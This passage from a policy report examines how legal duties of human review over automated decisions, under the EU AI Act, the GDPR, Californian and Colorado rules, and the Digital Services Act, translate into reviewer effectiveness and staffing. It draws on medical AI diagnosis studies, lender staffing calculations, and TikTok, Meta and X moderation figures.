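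*Time pressure* stops reviewers from using their skills. Colorado's rules count reasonable time as evidence of real review, and the EU's Platform Work Directive requires sufficient staff. Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare experiments by the time allowed, so their results can't show how much extra time helps. The Yale participants took about 26 minutes a task on average and still fell well short of the strongest models. More time will probably help a reviewer who would otherwise skip the payslips, and do less for one who is worse than the system at reading them.

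A reviewer without independent information can do little except repeat the system's reasoning or follow their own preferences. Colorado requires reviewers to consider primary evidence, while California's law on discipline and dismissal lets them rely on the data that produced the output. Colorado's approach has better support, though only indirectly. Berger and colleagues describe gains as well documented when people and AI judge a case independently and a statistical method combines their judgements. However, many oversight laws give the person the final decision, and this method does not. A bank could improve its accuracy by averaging the officer's estimate with the system's and still fail a legal test of whether the officer could change the outcome.

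*Lack of authority* is the easiest problem to address in written rules, as Article 26 of the AI Act and California's privacy rules both do. But authority does not improve reviewers' judgement, as the American judges show, and reviewers may not use it. In interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. The Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing overseers addresses part of this problem, but evidence of its effect will take time to emerge.

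### When the system is better than its reviewer

Human review is hardest to justify where AI clearly outperforms people, and diagnosis is becoming one of those areas. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests by their likely value and cost. According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

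These figures compare doctors with the system and do not measure what happens when a doctor checks its diagnoses, but they limit how much a checker could add. If the rates of 83% and 36% held for the same 100 patients, the system would be right and the doctor wrong for at least 47 of them, while the doctor would be right and the system wrong for at most 17. A doctor who always preferred her own diagnosis would reduce the number of correct diagnoses from 83 to 36. To help, she would need to recognise the few cases where the system was wrong and also find the right diagnosis.

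The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage over doctors. 박 reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that the doctors in the study were generalists, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged research with real patients at a Boston hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that in another 2026 study, on emergency diagnoses, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. A doctor's check is much more likely to help when the gap is that small.

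In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that human review is likely to make such systems worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their case. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis and a later review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone. They attribute this to algorithm aversion, which they consider strongest among highly trained experts, and to the loss of skill from relying on AI. They also cite chess, where teams of people and computers were once the strongest players, but computers alone had overtaken them by 2017.

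One of their better examples is a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. But the trial did not test AI with a doctor checking each dose. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have a financial interest in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

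On this evidence, human review probably adds errors when the system is far better than the reviewer, the case is ordinary and the reviewer can override freely. Defenders of oversight have replies, some of which are more convincing than others if this is true.

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" for now, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He may be right, but his point concerns what patients will accept and doesn't show that doctors catch AI errors. The physician Sumant Ranji bases his call for caution on medicine's decades of work to improve the quality of care (*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*). His argument is more useful because it gives hospitals a reason to measure whether care improves with and without the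 doctor's check.

Accountability is a stronger reason for human review, but the person who answers for a wrong diagnosis doesn't have to be the one who checked the file. Green would require public agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, include evidence that any human oversight works, and then submit the justification for public approval. This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system and expose oversight arrangements that nobody has tested.

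Another reason to keep a human reviewer, even a weak one, is that people tend to make different errors from AI systems, so even a less accurate person can notice something that two systems miss. A second AI system is cheaper and doesn't get tired, but if it learned from similar data, it may make the same mistakes as the first, and their agreement then proves little. In the bird experiment, the combination of human and AI reached 90%, when neither exceeded 81% alone. The hotel experiment shows that different errors help only if someone can tell whose judgement to trust. People's blind spots can also overlap with the machine's, particularly if it learned from their past decisions.

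The strongest argument for human review is that people may handle unfamiliar situations better than AI. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that in a few recent studies doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features, and that language models remain unpredictable when people deliberately try to trip them up. In a case study on lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG calls human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer may understand why an applicant has just moved savings between three countries when the scoring system has data on very few similar people.

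This is an argument for choosing which decisions to review. Suppose that in the earlier example, with 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, 30 of the errors are in 100 unusual files. If the same reviewer reads only those 100 files, they catch 12 errors and create one or two, which leaves about 39 errors in all. If they also read the other 900, they catch 8 more errors but create about 18, which brings the total back up to 49.

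Unusual files are hard to find because a system can assign high confidence to a wrong answer on a case it hasn't identified as unusual. A bank would need a way to flag these files that doesn't depend on the system's confidence, and it would also need to review a random sample of ordinary files to check what the flagging missed. The AI Act allows this kind of selective review, but Washington's insurance law does not. At ten minutes a file, a reviewer who reads only the flagged files needs about 17 hours instead of 167, not counting the sample.

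## How a legal duty turns into hours of review work

The work that a review duty creates depends on how many decisions reach a person and how long each one takes. For a whole organisation over a year, the calculation is:

staff needed = (decisions per year × share sent to a person × minutes per review) ÷ productive minutes per employee per year

The result is in *full-time equivalents*, each equal to the work one full-time employee does in a year. In this example, an invented lender about eight times the size of the bank in the earlier examples uses a system that decides 1,000,000 applications a year and refuses 300,000. Each employee has 1,500 productive hours a year, or 90,000 minutes, after holidays, illness, training and meetings.

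| What the lender has to do | Calculation | Full-time equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One officer spends ten minutes on every refusal | 300,000 × 10 ÷ 90,000 | 33 |
| Two officers each spend ten minutes on every refusal | 300,000 × 20 ÷ 90,000 | 67 |
| An officer spends thirty minutes on the 2% of refusals that applicants contest | 6,000 × 30 ÷ 90,000 | 2 |
| An officer spends five seconds on every refusal | 25,000 ÷ 90,000 | 0.3 |
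| Someone staffs one monitoring post round the clock | 8,760 hours ÷ 1,500 hours | 5.8 |

A law that requires only "a human" is compatible with every row, and the largest figure is 240 times the smallest. Employment therefore depends far more on who triggers the review and how long it must take than on whether the law mentions a human.

### Appeals, monitoring posts and deadlines

Review on request usually needs few people because few applicants ask, but it can need many if each review takes a long time. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) estimated the cost of appeals over promotion and performance-related pay under SB 7, a bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. It assumed that 5% of the workers concerned would appeal each year and that each appeal would take 6 to 12 hours, including time to compile documents and confer with managers. The total was 715,454 to 1,430,909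 hours a year, or 358 to 715 extra human resources staff working 2,000 hours each. At 1,500 hours each, the figure used for the lender, 477 to 954 staff would be needed.

With the same assumptions, the lender would receive 15,000 appeals a year and need 60 to 120 people to answer them, more than it would need to spend ten minutes checking each of its 300,000 refusals. A dispute about a promotion probably takes longer than one about a loan, and CalChamber, as an employers' lobby, has reason to choose high figures. The July 2025 version of SB 7 also limited appeals to discipline, dismissal and account deactivation, so most of the appeals CalChamber predicted would never have happened. But CalChamber expected so many because the bill required notice, an easy appeal and protection from retaliation, and that reasoning is sensible, since all three make people more likely to ask for a review.

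Monitoring hours depend on how long someone has to be on duty rather than on the number of cases. On Baum and Laux's reading of Article 14 of the AI Act, a monitoring post could be enough without the 33 reviewers, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still require someone to take part in each refusal. If applications doubled, case-by-case review would need 67 people, while the monitoring post would still need 5.8 as long as one person on duty could keep up.

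At 1,000,000 applications a year, the person at that post sees a decision about every 32 seconds. At that rate, they can notice a sudden rise in refusals but can't judge each one. The lender could also hold decisions overnight and staff the post for 40 hours a week, which takes 1.4 full-time equivalents. Operators of driverless vehicles can't leave a stuck car until morning, and their staffing also depends on how many vehicles each remote worker handles.

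Deadlines also affect how many officers the lender needs. If refusals double for a week in December and applicants must get an answer the next day, the lender needs the equivalent of 67 officers that week, even though 33 are enough on average. Colorado's limit of 45 days for a requested review would let the lender spread the same work over the following weeks.

For a small organisation, the formula can understate the staffing needed. A lender with 1,500 refusals a year would need only 15 hours a year to review the 2% that applicants contest, but it still needs a trained reviewer and someone to cover when that person is away. The July 2025 version of SB 7 also barred anyone involved in the original decision from hearing the appeal. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) gives an illustrative cost of $3 million a year, assuming that ten state bodies would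 each hire two people at $150,000 a year per person. The committee did not know how many state bodies used such systems or how many workers would appeal.

### How firms can reduce the work

A lender that faces the cost of 33 reviewers can change almost every term in the formula.

The lender can send fewer refusals to a person. If officers see only the one refusal in five that falls close to the cut-off score, the lender needs about seven officers. This can be good practice if it selects the files where human review helps most, but a lender may choose the files that are quickest to read. It could also redesign the process so that fewer cases count as refusals, for example by having the software keep requesting documents until the applicant gives up. Khan warns that businesses can win over the public by claiming that a person is somewhere in the process while they push for workers merely to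 monitor it.

Cutting the time per case is simpler. At three minutes a file, the lender needs ten officers, and its records still include a human decision on every refusal. Bauer (2026) explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators find this hard to detect because they can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could still recognise a wrong output and override it. Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. A regulator who checked only the clinicians' training and authority would probably have found nothing wrong.

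Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, considers whether a supplier could prove that its human review is real by promising to pay when it fails. If a missed error costs the client €10,000 and the client can prove the failure only half the time, the payment must be at least €20,000 to compensate the client on average. The supplier must also be able to afford it, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment larger than the loss. In Bauer's model, courts in some countries may keep awarding only the actual loss, which would make the promise too small to distinguish a real reviewer from a sham one. The model is theoretical, and Bauer knows of no court that has ruled on the question.

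If the lender moves the work offshore, the total stays at 33 jobs, but they are in another country. Uber had its reviewers in Kraków, though the Amsterdam judges' objections to their work could apply equally to a reviewer in London. Article 26 of the AI Act does not require overseers to work in the same country as the people affected. If reviewers abroad cost a third as much, the lender could spend three times as long on each file for the same money, though it seems more likely to keep the saving.

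The lender could also have AI assist the reviewer. If a language model summarised each file and drafted the officer's reasons, a ten-minute review might take four minutes, and the lender would need about 13 officers. But the officer would then be relying on a second AI system. If its summary left out the payslip that contradicts the score, the officer would lose the independent information that made the review worthwhile. Colorado's rules forbid this kind of help in a requested review, but most of the other laws described above don't mention it.

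Giving the task to existing staff may be the most common response, because it needs no recruitment. The 33 full-time equivalents come to 50,000 hours a year, or 125 hours for each of 400 branch employees. No new jobs would appear in employment figures. If the lender didn't reduce the employees' other duties, they would have to work longer or rush the reviews.

Finally, a firm can drop the system or never build it. Some small companies told researchers that they might avoid producing regulated AI altogether (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*). The lender has little reason to do this. It would need 333 officers to spend half an hour on each of its 1,000,000 applications, so automation with 33 reviewers still saves it 300 salaries. A review duty is more likely to stop a system that would save only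 a little work even without review.

### Jobs kept and jobs lost

An oversight mandate can keep or create review jobs at firms that automate, but it may also reduce employment by clarifying how to automate lawfully, which encourages more firms to do so. Unions that support such laws have the first effect in mind. The second gets less attention, perhaps because the people it affects work at firms that have not yet automated.

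Suppose there are 100 lenders like the one above, each with 333 loan officers. Without an oversight law, 40 of them would automate and keep no reviewers. A law that requires ten minutes of review on every refusal adds 33 jobs at each of these 40 lenders, or about 1,330 in all. But the law may also lead other lenders to automate by settling their legal doubts. Each lender that does so replaces 333 officers with 33 reviewers, a loss of 300 jobs. If five more lenders automate for this reason, the law reduces employment overall.

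Under a law that requires only review on request, the same 40 lenders add two posts each, 80 in all. If one more lender then automates, it loses about 331 posts, four times as many as the law created. A weak duty is therefore more likely than a demanding one to reduce jobs overall, provided that it also gives companies enough certainty to automate. Britain's 2025 Act, which relies mainly on review on request, may be an example.

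An oversight mandate can also slow automation. In the consultation that Renda and colleagues analysed, some respondents warned that compulsory oversight could deter or delay fully automated technologies in Europe. In the example, each lender that the law deters from automating keeps 333 loan officers, ten times as many posts as the law creates at a lender that automates. The largest effect on jobs could therefore come from firms that do not automate and so employ no reviewers.

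There is little evidence on which way companies respond. Human oversight was a recurring concern in the interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief that recommends updating the oversight provisions. Clearer provisions might persuade some hesitant companies to go ahead, but the brief does not measure how many are waiting. The example also leaves out that cheaper lending might bring in more applications, and that some displaced officers would find other work at the same lender.

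### What officials expected oversight to cost

The main European figure for the cost of human oversight is a 2021 forecast by Renda and colleagues, made for the European Commission before the AI Act became law. They put the cost at €7,764 for each AI system, made up of €6,400 a year for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of administration, including training. The five requirements they costed came to about €29,277 in total, or 17% of the €170,000 they assumed a typical system was worth.

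The researchers acknowledged that they had to make many assumptions, because they didn't know how many existing systems had too little oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would consider meaningful, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems. At a workshop on the study's certification section, most of the experts also said that the hourly wage it used, €32, was too low for people who work in AI.

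The larger problem for anyone counting jobs is that the estimate does not change with the number of decisions a system makes. At the lender, a tenth of a post is 150 hours a year, enough for 300 half-hour reviews or 1.8 seconds on each refusal. Spending ten minutes on every refusal would cost the lender €1.6 million a year at the study's own wage, about 200 times the estimate for oversight. The estimate makes sense only if oversight means occasional monitoring by a specialist, which may well be how many deployers will interpret Article 26.

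The same study can be used to make a rough forecast of how many posts oversight would require. It projected that companies in the EU would invest between €31.7 billion and €66.3 billion in AI in 2025, and it counted every €170,000 as one system, which implies between 186,000 and 390,000 systems. If each system needed a tenth of a post, overseeing all of them would require between 19,000 and 39,000 posts. If only one system in ten were high-risk, overseeing the high-risk systems would require between 1,900 and 3,900. The forecast can't yet be tested against what companies do, because the number of systems is inferred from projected investment and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

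California has produced newer figures for the privacy rules that include its test of human involvement. In an assessment of a draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) assumed that a business would spend four to six hours a day for about a quarter of a year complying with the part on automated decisions. It priced this time at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour, which gave $21,874 to $32,810 for each business in the first year. The draft already let businesses offer an appeal to a person instead of an opt-out, but the calculation has no separate item for the people who would hear the appeals. Like the European study, it mostly estimates the cost of setting up a system and covers little of the daily work of review.

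The agency also forecast the effect on employment, which is the closest thing to an official estimate of how such rules affect jobs. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reports that the agency's draft assessment predicted losses peaking at 126,000 jobs in 2030, and argues that the agency understated the costs. After the agency narrowed the rules, the expected ten-year cost to businesses fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* for the final rules predicts 92,000 jobs eliminated in 2028 and 358,000 created in 2037.

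Neither number is much use for estimating the effect of human oversight, because the forecasts cover a whole package of rules. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.0 billion of the draft's $3.5 billion first-year cost, and automated decisions for $835 million. The benefit that the agency could quantify was a reduction in cybercrime, worth $1.0 billion in 2028 and $111 billion in 2037. Any jobs resulting from that reduction would be spread across the economy, and few would involve reviewing a decision.

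Cost estimates for other Californian bills also combine oversight with other duties. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, published by AEI, a think tank critical of the bill's cost, quotes an official analysis estimating that AB 1018 could cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But the bill required audits by outside firms as well as appeals.

Enforcement also needs staff. California's Labor Commissioner expected SB 7 to cost at least $570,000 a year after the first year, enough for about four people at the $150,000 per person that the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations used. The commissioner would have needed more money to handle "more than a few dozen" complaints a year. A May 2026 California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 947, which Newsom did sign, estimated the department's annual costs to be at least in the millions.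 A law can therefore create identifiable government jobs while the employers it covers spread the review work among their existing managers.

### What nurses and train crews can tell us

No published study appears to estimate the effect of AI oversight mandates on employment. Such a study is difficult because many of the strictest duties take effect in 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR is older, but it began to apply in every EU member state on the same day in 2018, leaving none for comparison. Employment statistics also have no separate category for loan officers who spend part of the week checking an AI system's output. A researcher might do better by comparing insurers' medical reviewers in states that have required a doctor to confirm denials with those in states that have not.

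The closest causal evidence comes from laws that set a minimum number of workers. California passed a law on nurse staffing in 1999, and from 2004 its hospitals could assign each nurse no more than six patients on general medical and surgical wards. The limit fell to five in 2005. *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) compared hospitals that had fallen short of the standard with hospitals that had already met it. The mandate reduced the number of patients per nurse where staffing had been low, but patient safety there did not improve relative to the other hospitals on the measures studied.

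Nursing homes show how employers respond when a law sets minimum hours of work but not the skill required. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied such laws in California and Ohio. Nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average, but homes relied more on aides relative to professional nurses and cut staff who did not provide direct care. Some aspects of care still improved. A law that required ten minutes of human review without requiring competence would probably have a similar effect at the lender, which could hire cheaper reviewers and cut other staff to pay for them.

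These results support the idea that a mandate can create jobs if it sets a number that inspectors can check. An inspector can count the nurses on a ward, but can't easily tell whether a loan officer read a file or only opened it. Most AI oversight laws set no number. The AI Act's rule that two people must verify a face match comes closest to a nurse ratio, and the Platform Work Directive's requirement for sufficient staff is a weaker version. A lender also has more ways to avoid the cost than a hospital does, because it can make loan decisions without reviewers, while a hospital can't care for patients without nurses.

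A closer parallel is a rule that keeps people working alongside machines that might otherwise replace them. PYMNTS reports that Long Beach, California, now limits self-checkout kiosks amid fears for retail jobs. The city requires one employee for every three kiosks, and some supermarkets responded by closing their kiosks. The closures probably kept more cashiers at work than the ratio did. An oversight law can have a similar effect when it deters a lender from automating.

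Train crews are the best-known case, though the evidence is more historical than statistical. In April 2024, the US Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. The large freight railways already ran most of their trains with two people, so the rule mainly stopped them from removing the second. It could preserve thousands of jobs without creating many, so a study of new hiring alone would find almost no effect.

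Jobs can be challenged when their original purpose disappears, as happened to railway firemen. They tended the boilers on steam locomotives, and union agreements kept many of them on diesel locomotives, which had no boiler fire. Their unions argued that a second person keeping watch in the cab made trains safer. In 1963 an arbitration board allowed the railways to abolish about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The agreements had protected those jobs for decades, so even a requirement for little more than a person's presence can support employment for a long time. The work of loan officers who approve every refusal in five seconds could also be challenged as unnecessary, but far fewer jobs would be at stake because their reviews add up to only 0.3 of a post.

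## Content moderation: the duty to review complaints and the number of moderators

Few employers publish how many people check the decisions of their automated systems, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest social media companies to do so. These companies use software and staff for *content moderation*, which means finding posts, videos and accounts that break the law or the platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. The DSA also gives users a right to human review of these decisions, so content moderation has the best public record of staffing where the law requires such review. At TikTok, the number of moderators for the EU has fallen by about 41% since the first half of 2024.

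### Software decides first, people hear complaints

The DSA lets platforms use software alone to make the first decision, such as deleting a video or suspending an account, as long as they give the user reasons and disclose the automation. Users then have at least six months to complain through the platform's own system, and so do people who reported a post that the platform left up. Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints, and forbids platforms from making them solely by automated means.

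This is review on request, but the wording is looser than Colorado's. "Supervision" could describe a moderator who watches the video and decides the complaint, or one who approves batches of answers proposed by software. The ban on solely automated decisions suggests that a person must contribute something to each decision, but the Act does not define how much or set a minimum time.

The DSA sets no staffing level either. Asked about changes at TikTok, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen said on behalf of the European Commission that the DSA "does not prescribe any specific rules about the resources" for moderation, but that the largest platforms should still dedicate enough resources to moderate diligently (Virkkunen, 2025). A union of moderators would find the DSA harder to use than the Platform Work Directive, which expressly requires sufficient staff.

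Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year how many moderators they have for each official EU language. They must also report how accurate their automated systems are and how many complaints they receive.

### How much work the complaints create

Few people contest any given kind of decision, but social media platforms make so many decisions that they receive millions of complaints a month. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish ministry's study of eight platforms, reports that TikTok received 2.5 million complaints a month in the second half of 2025, Instagram 1.4 million, Facebook 1.1 million, and the other five between about 21,000 and 105,000 each. Together, the eight platforms received complaints at a rate of about 63 million a year.

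The following estimates of the staff needed to review the complaints use the same 1,500 productive hours per employee as the example of the invented lender. The times per complaint are assumptions because platforms don't publish them.

| Time per complaint | Full-time equivalents at TikTok | Full-time equivalents at all eight platforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 112 | 235 |
| 1 minute | 335 | 704 |
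| 5 minutes | 1,675 | 3,521 |
| 10 minutes | 3,350 | 7,042 |

TikTok reported 3,674 moderators for the same period. If each complaint took ten minutes to review, complaints would occupy about nine in ten of them, so the average review is probably far shorter. A minute may be enough to review a dance clip that software mistook for nudity, but not a long video about a war. If each complaint took a minute, Article 20(6) would reserve a few hundred jobs at TikTok for people, though the company might have kept some of those jobs anyway.

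Complaints may also be taking up a growing share of moderators' work. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, and automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). That leaves roughly 7 million removals with some human involvement, while users submitted about 15 million complaints. Moderators also review posts that they leave up, so this comparison doesn't cover all their work.

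Users contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms overturned 30% of them, according to European Commission figures in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* (2026). If the overturned decisions were mistakes, handling complaints is a good use of reviewers, because at an error rate of 30% even the mediocre reviewer from the earlier example would correct far more decisions than they spoiled. But the figure does not show how many of the other 70% were also wrong, or whether a person or a second piece of software spotted the mistakes.

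Users who lose a complaint can take the dispute to an independent settlement body, a small outside check. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) lists 173 such disputes in the second half of 2024. The bodies closed 59 of them, disagreeing with TikTok in 17, agreeing in 13 and issuing no formal decision in 29. Users who pursue a dispute this far probably have stronger cases than most, so these results are weak evidence about the millions of complaints that never reach a settlement body.

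According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has provisionally found that the way Meta lets users challenge moderation decisions does not comply with the Digital Services Act.

### TikTok's moderators from 2023 to 2026

TikTok's reports provide the most useful series. AFP's *TikTok removed 4mn 'violative' videos in EU last month* gives the first count, Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024) gives the next two, and Social Media Today (2025, 2026) gives the later ones.

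| Period | EU moderators | EU users (millions) | Moderators per million users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 6,125 | 136 | 45 |
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 | 142 | 44 |
| January to June 2024 | 6,354 | 150 | 42 |
| July to December 2024 | 5,807 | 159 | 36 |
| January to June 2025 | about 4,530 | 170 | 27 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,674 | 178 | 21 |
| January to June 2026 | 3,738 | 189 | 20 |

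The figure for early 2025 is calculated from the 26% fall since September 2023 that Social Media Today reported. Over the whole series, users rose by 39% while the number of moderators per million users fell by more than half.

The number of moderators rose slightly in early 2024, but the mix of moderators changed. Kroet reported that TikTok cut its English-language moderators from 2,334 to 1,498 and its German ones from 837 to 597, while increasing those who review profiles or photos and need no particular language from 413 to 1,508. Yet TikTok wrote in its own report that some problems require deep knowledge of a region's language and culture. Moderators chosen without a language requirement may not be able to judge, for example, whether a German joke about a minister is a threat.

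The last two rows follow different rules from the first five because a new reporting template took effect on 1 July 2025. Platforms may now count a moderator under a language only if the moderator speaks it at level B2 or above, the fourth of six levels on the European scale, so some moderators could have dropped out of the count without losing their jobs. TikTok's reported removals also rose from about 24.5 million to 112 million in the half-year when the template took effect. Growth in use can hardly explain that rise, so TikTok probably changed how it counted removals.

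The template can't explain most of the fall in moderators, however. Under the old rules, the count had already dropped by about 1,820 from its peak, which is two thirds of the decline to 3,674. Only the remaining 860 or so could come from the new rules. The count rose by 64 between the two reports under the new template, so the decline may have stopped, though two reports are too few to tell.

A more basic problem is that the reports count moderators rather than the hours they work. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes that few platforms state whether their moderators work full time or only a few hours a month. If TikTok had replaced two part-time moderators with one full-time employee, its count would have fallen even if the total hours of moderation had stayed the same.

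### Meta and X

Meta's figures are harder to use, because Facebook and Instagram share moderators and each person can appear under several languages. For the second half of 2025, Meta listed 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish and 1,923 who speak Portuguese, but only three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) point out in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that Meta's moderators for languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also review content from outside the EU. Some of the moderators listed in Meta's European report may therefore also handle complaints from Brazil.

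X listed 2,294 moderators in its first report in 2023. Its report for late 2025 lists slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators across all languages, which is impossible. X has moderators for nine of the EU's 24 official languages, and none who speak Danish.

Meta plans to move 90% of its content review to AI and claims that the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people. Its employees told the Guardian otherwise in November 2026. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Meta would save on wages and the employees may be defending their colleagues' jobs.

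Even if Meta's figure is accurate, it matters which mistakes the AI avoids. A system that acts only in obvious cases will rarely delete a harmless post, but it will leave many harmful ones up. Facebook's own figures for late 2025, which Trujillo and colleagues collected, fit this pattern. Its automated systems were right 96% of the time when they acted, but they caught only 52% of the content they should have caught. The Danish study also cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies. Forbidding less content reduces the need for reviewers even if the AI has not improved.

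Companies have laid off moderators in Ireland, Spain and Britain, but these cuts are difficult to find in the DSA reports, which count moderators by language and not by country. If a company moved a Spanish-speaking post from Barcelona to Bogotá, the count for Spanish could stay the same.

### What more moderators would achieve

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to estimate how much difference staffing could make to hate speech moderation. They started from every public tweet posted on Twitter (now X) during one day in September 2022, and native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed violent ones no more often than the rest.

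Software alone could not solve the problem, because any setting that caught most of the hateful tweets also flagged many harmless ones. The language model GPT-5.1 did no better. Newer models may do better, but even the native speakers agreed only moderately about what counted as hate. The software was much better at ranking tweets, since about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores.

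The simulation uses this ranking to decide what people should read. Software sorts tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they received in their first ten minutes, and moderators work down from the top. The number they get through in a day is:

tweets reviewed = (moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day) ÷ reviewers per tweet

In the main version, three people check each tweet, and each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, for eight hours a day. Each moderator therefore adds about 267 fully reviewed tweets a day.

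Tonneau and colleagues assumed that 31% of the moderation staff X reported in 2023 dealt with hate speech. That would be enough to prevent 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. The reduction was meaningful for English, French and German users but almost zero for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users.

Much larger reductions are possible, but the number of moderators needed depends heavily on how carefully they work. This table covers all eight languages in the study and gives costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

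| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators needed to prevent 80% of engagement | Cost | Moderators needed to review 80% of hateful tweets | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% | 13,327 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 8,885 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 4,442 | 2.8% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets takes less review work than finding every one, because few of them attract an audience. Two thirds got no reaction in the first ten minutes, and 11% received four fifths of the reactions. A platform can protect most users by reviewing the popular tweets first, though this doesn't help someone who receives a threat that nobody else has seen.

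The result in the last row may be less favourable than it looks, because the simulation assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read, however fast they go. It therefore doesn't measure how many more mistakes one person makes in 18 seconds than three people make in 36 seconds each. It also assumes that the platform removes the tweets soon after users post them.

The employment figures are probably too low. Each "moderator" in the table is a post filled for eight hours every day of the year, or 2,920 hours. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that allowing for holidays would add only about 6% to the headcount, which implies that each employee works about 53 hours a week, all year. If each employee worked 1,500 productive hours a year, the 21,665 posts would need about 42,000 employees.

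Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate their resources, not because of technical limits. They put the cost of preventing 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets at about 1.3% of revenue and compare it with the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, which is 10% of turnover. The DSA's maximum fine of 6% exceeds the cost for French and German combined.

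The comparison shows that a platform could afford more moderators, but a maximum fine is a weak incentive if regulators rarely impose fines near it. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. Neither the DSA nor the British Act requires a platform to prevent 80% of exposure to hate speech, so a company can comply with the complaint rule and still employ far fewer moderators than the number recommended on the basis of the simulation.

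### Germany's earlier law

Before the DSA, Germany had a stricter law, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which came into force in October 2017. It gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly illegal posts and generally a week to remove other illegal posts. The maximum fine was €50 million. The DSA largely replaced the act in 2024.

Short deadlines ought to increase the number of moderators, because a platform needs enough people to meet them on its busiest days. According to press reports, Facebook's moderation centres in Berlin and Essen employed about 1,200 people around the time the deadlines began to apply in January 2018. But Facebook had announced in May 2017 that it would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it already had worldwide, so it might have hired some of the German staff anyway. No published study appears to separate the effect of the deadlines from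 that of the worldwide expansion.

The hate speech simulation weakly suggests that NetzDG affected hiring. At X's reported staffing in 2023, moderators could have reviewed about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only about 1% of those in Spanish, even though Spanish had almost ten times as many tweets. Hiring German speakers to comply with NetzDG would produce this pattern. However, French was also relatively well staffed, and France had no comparable law in force.

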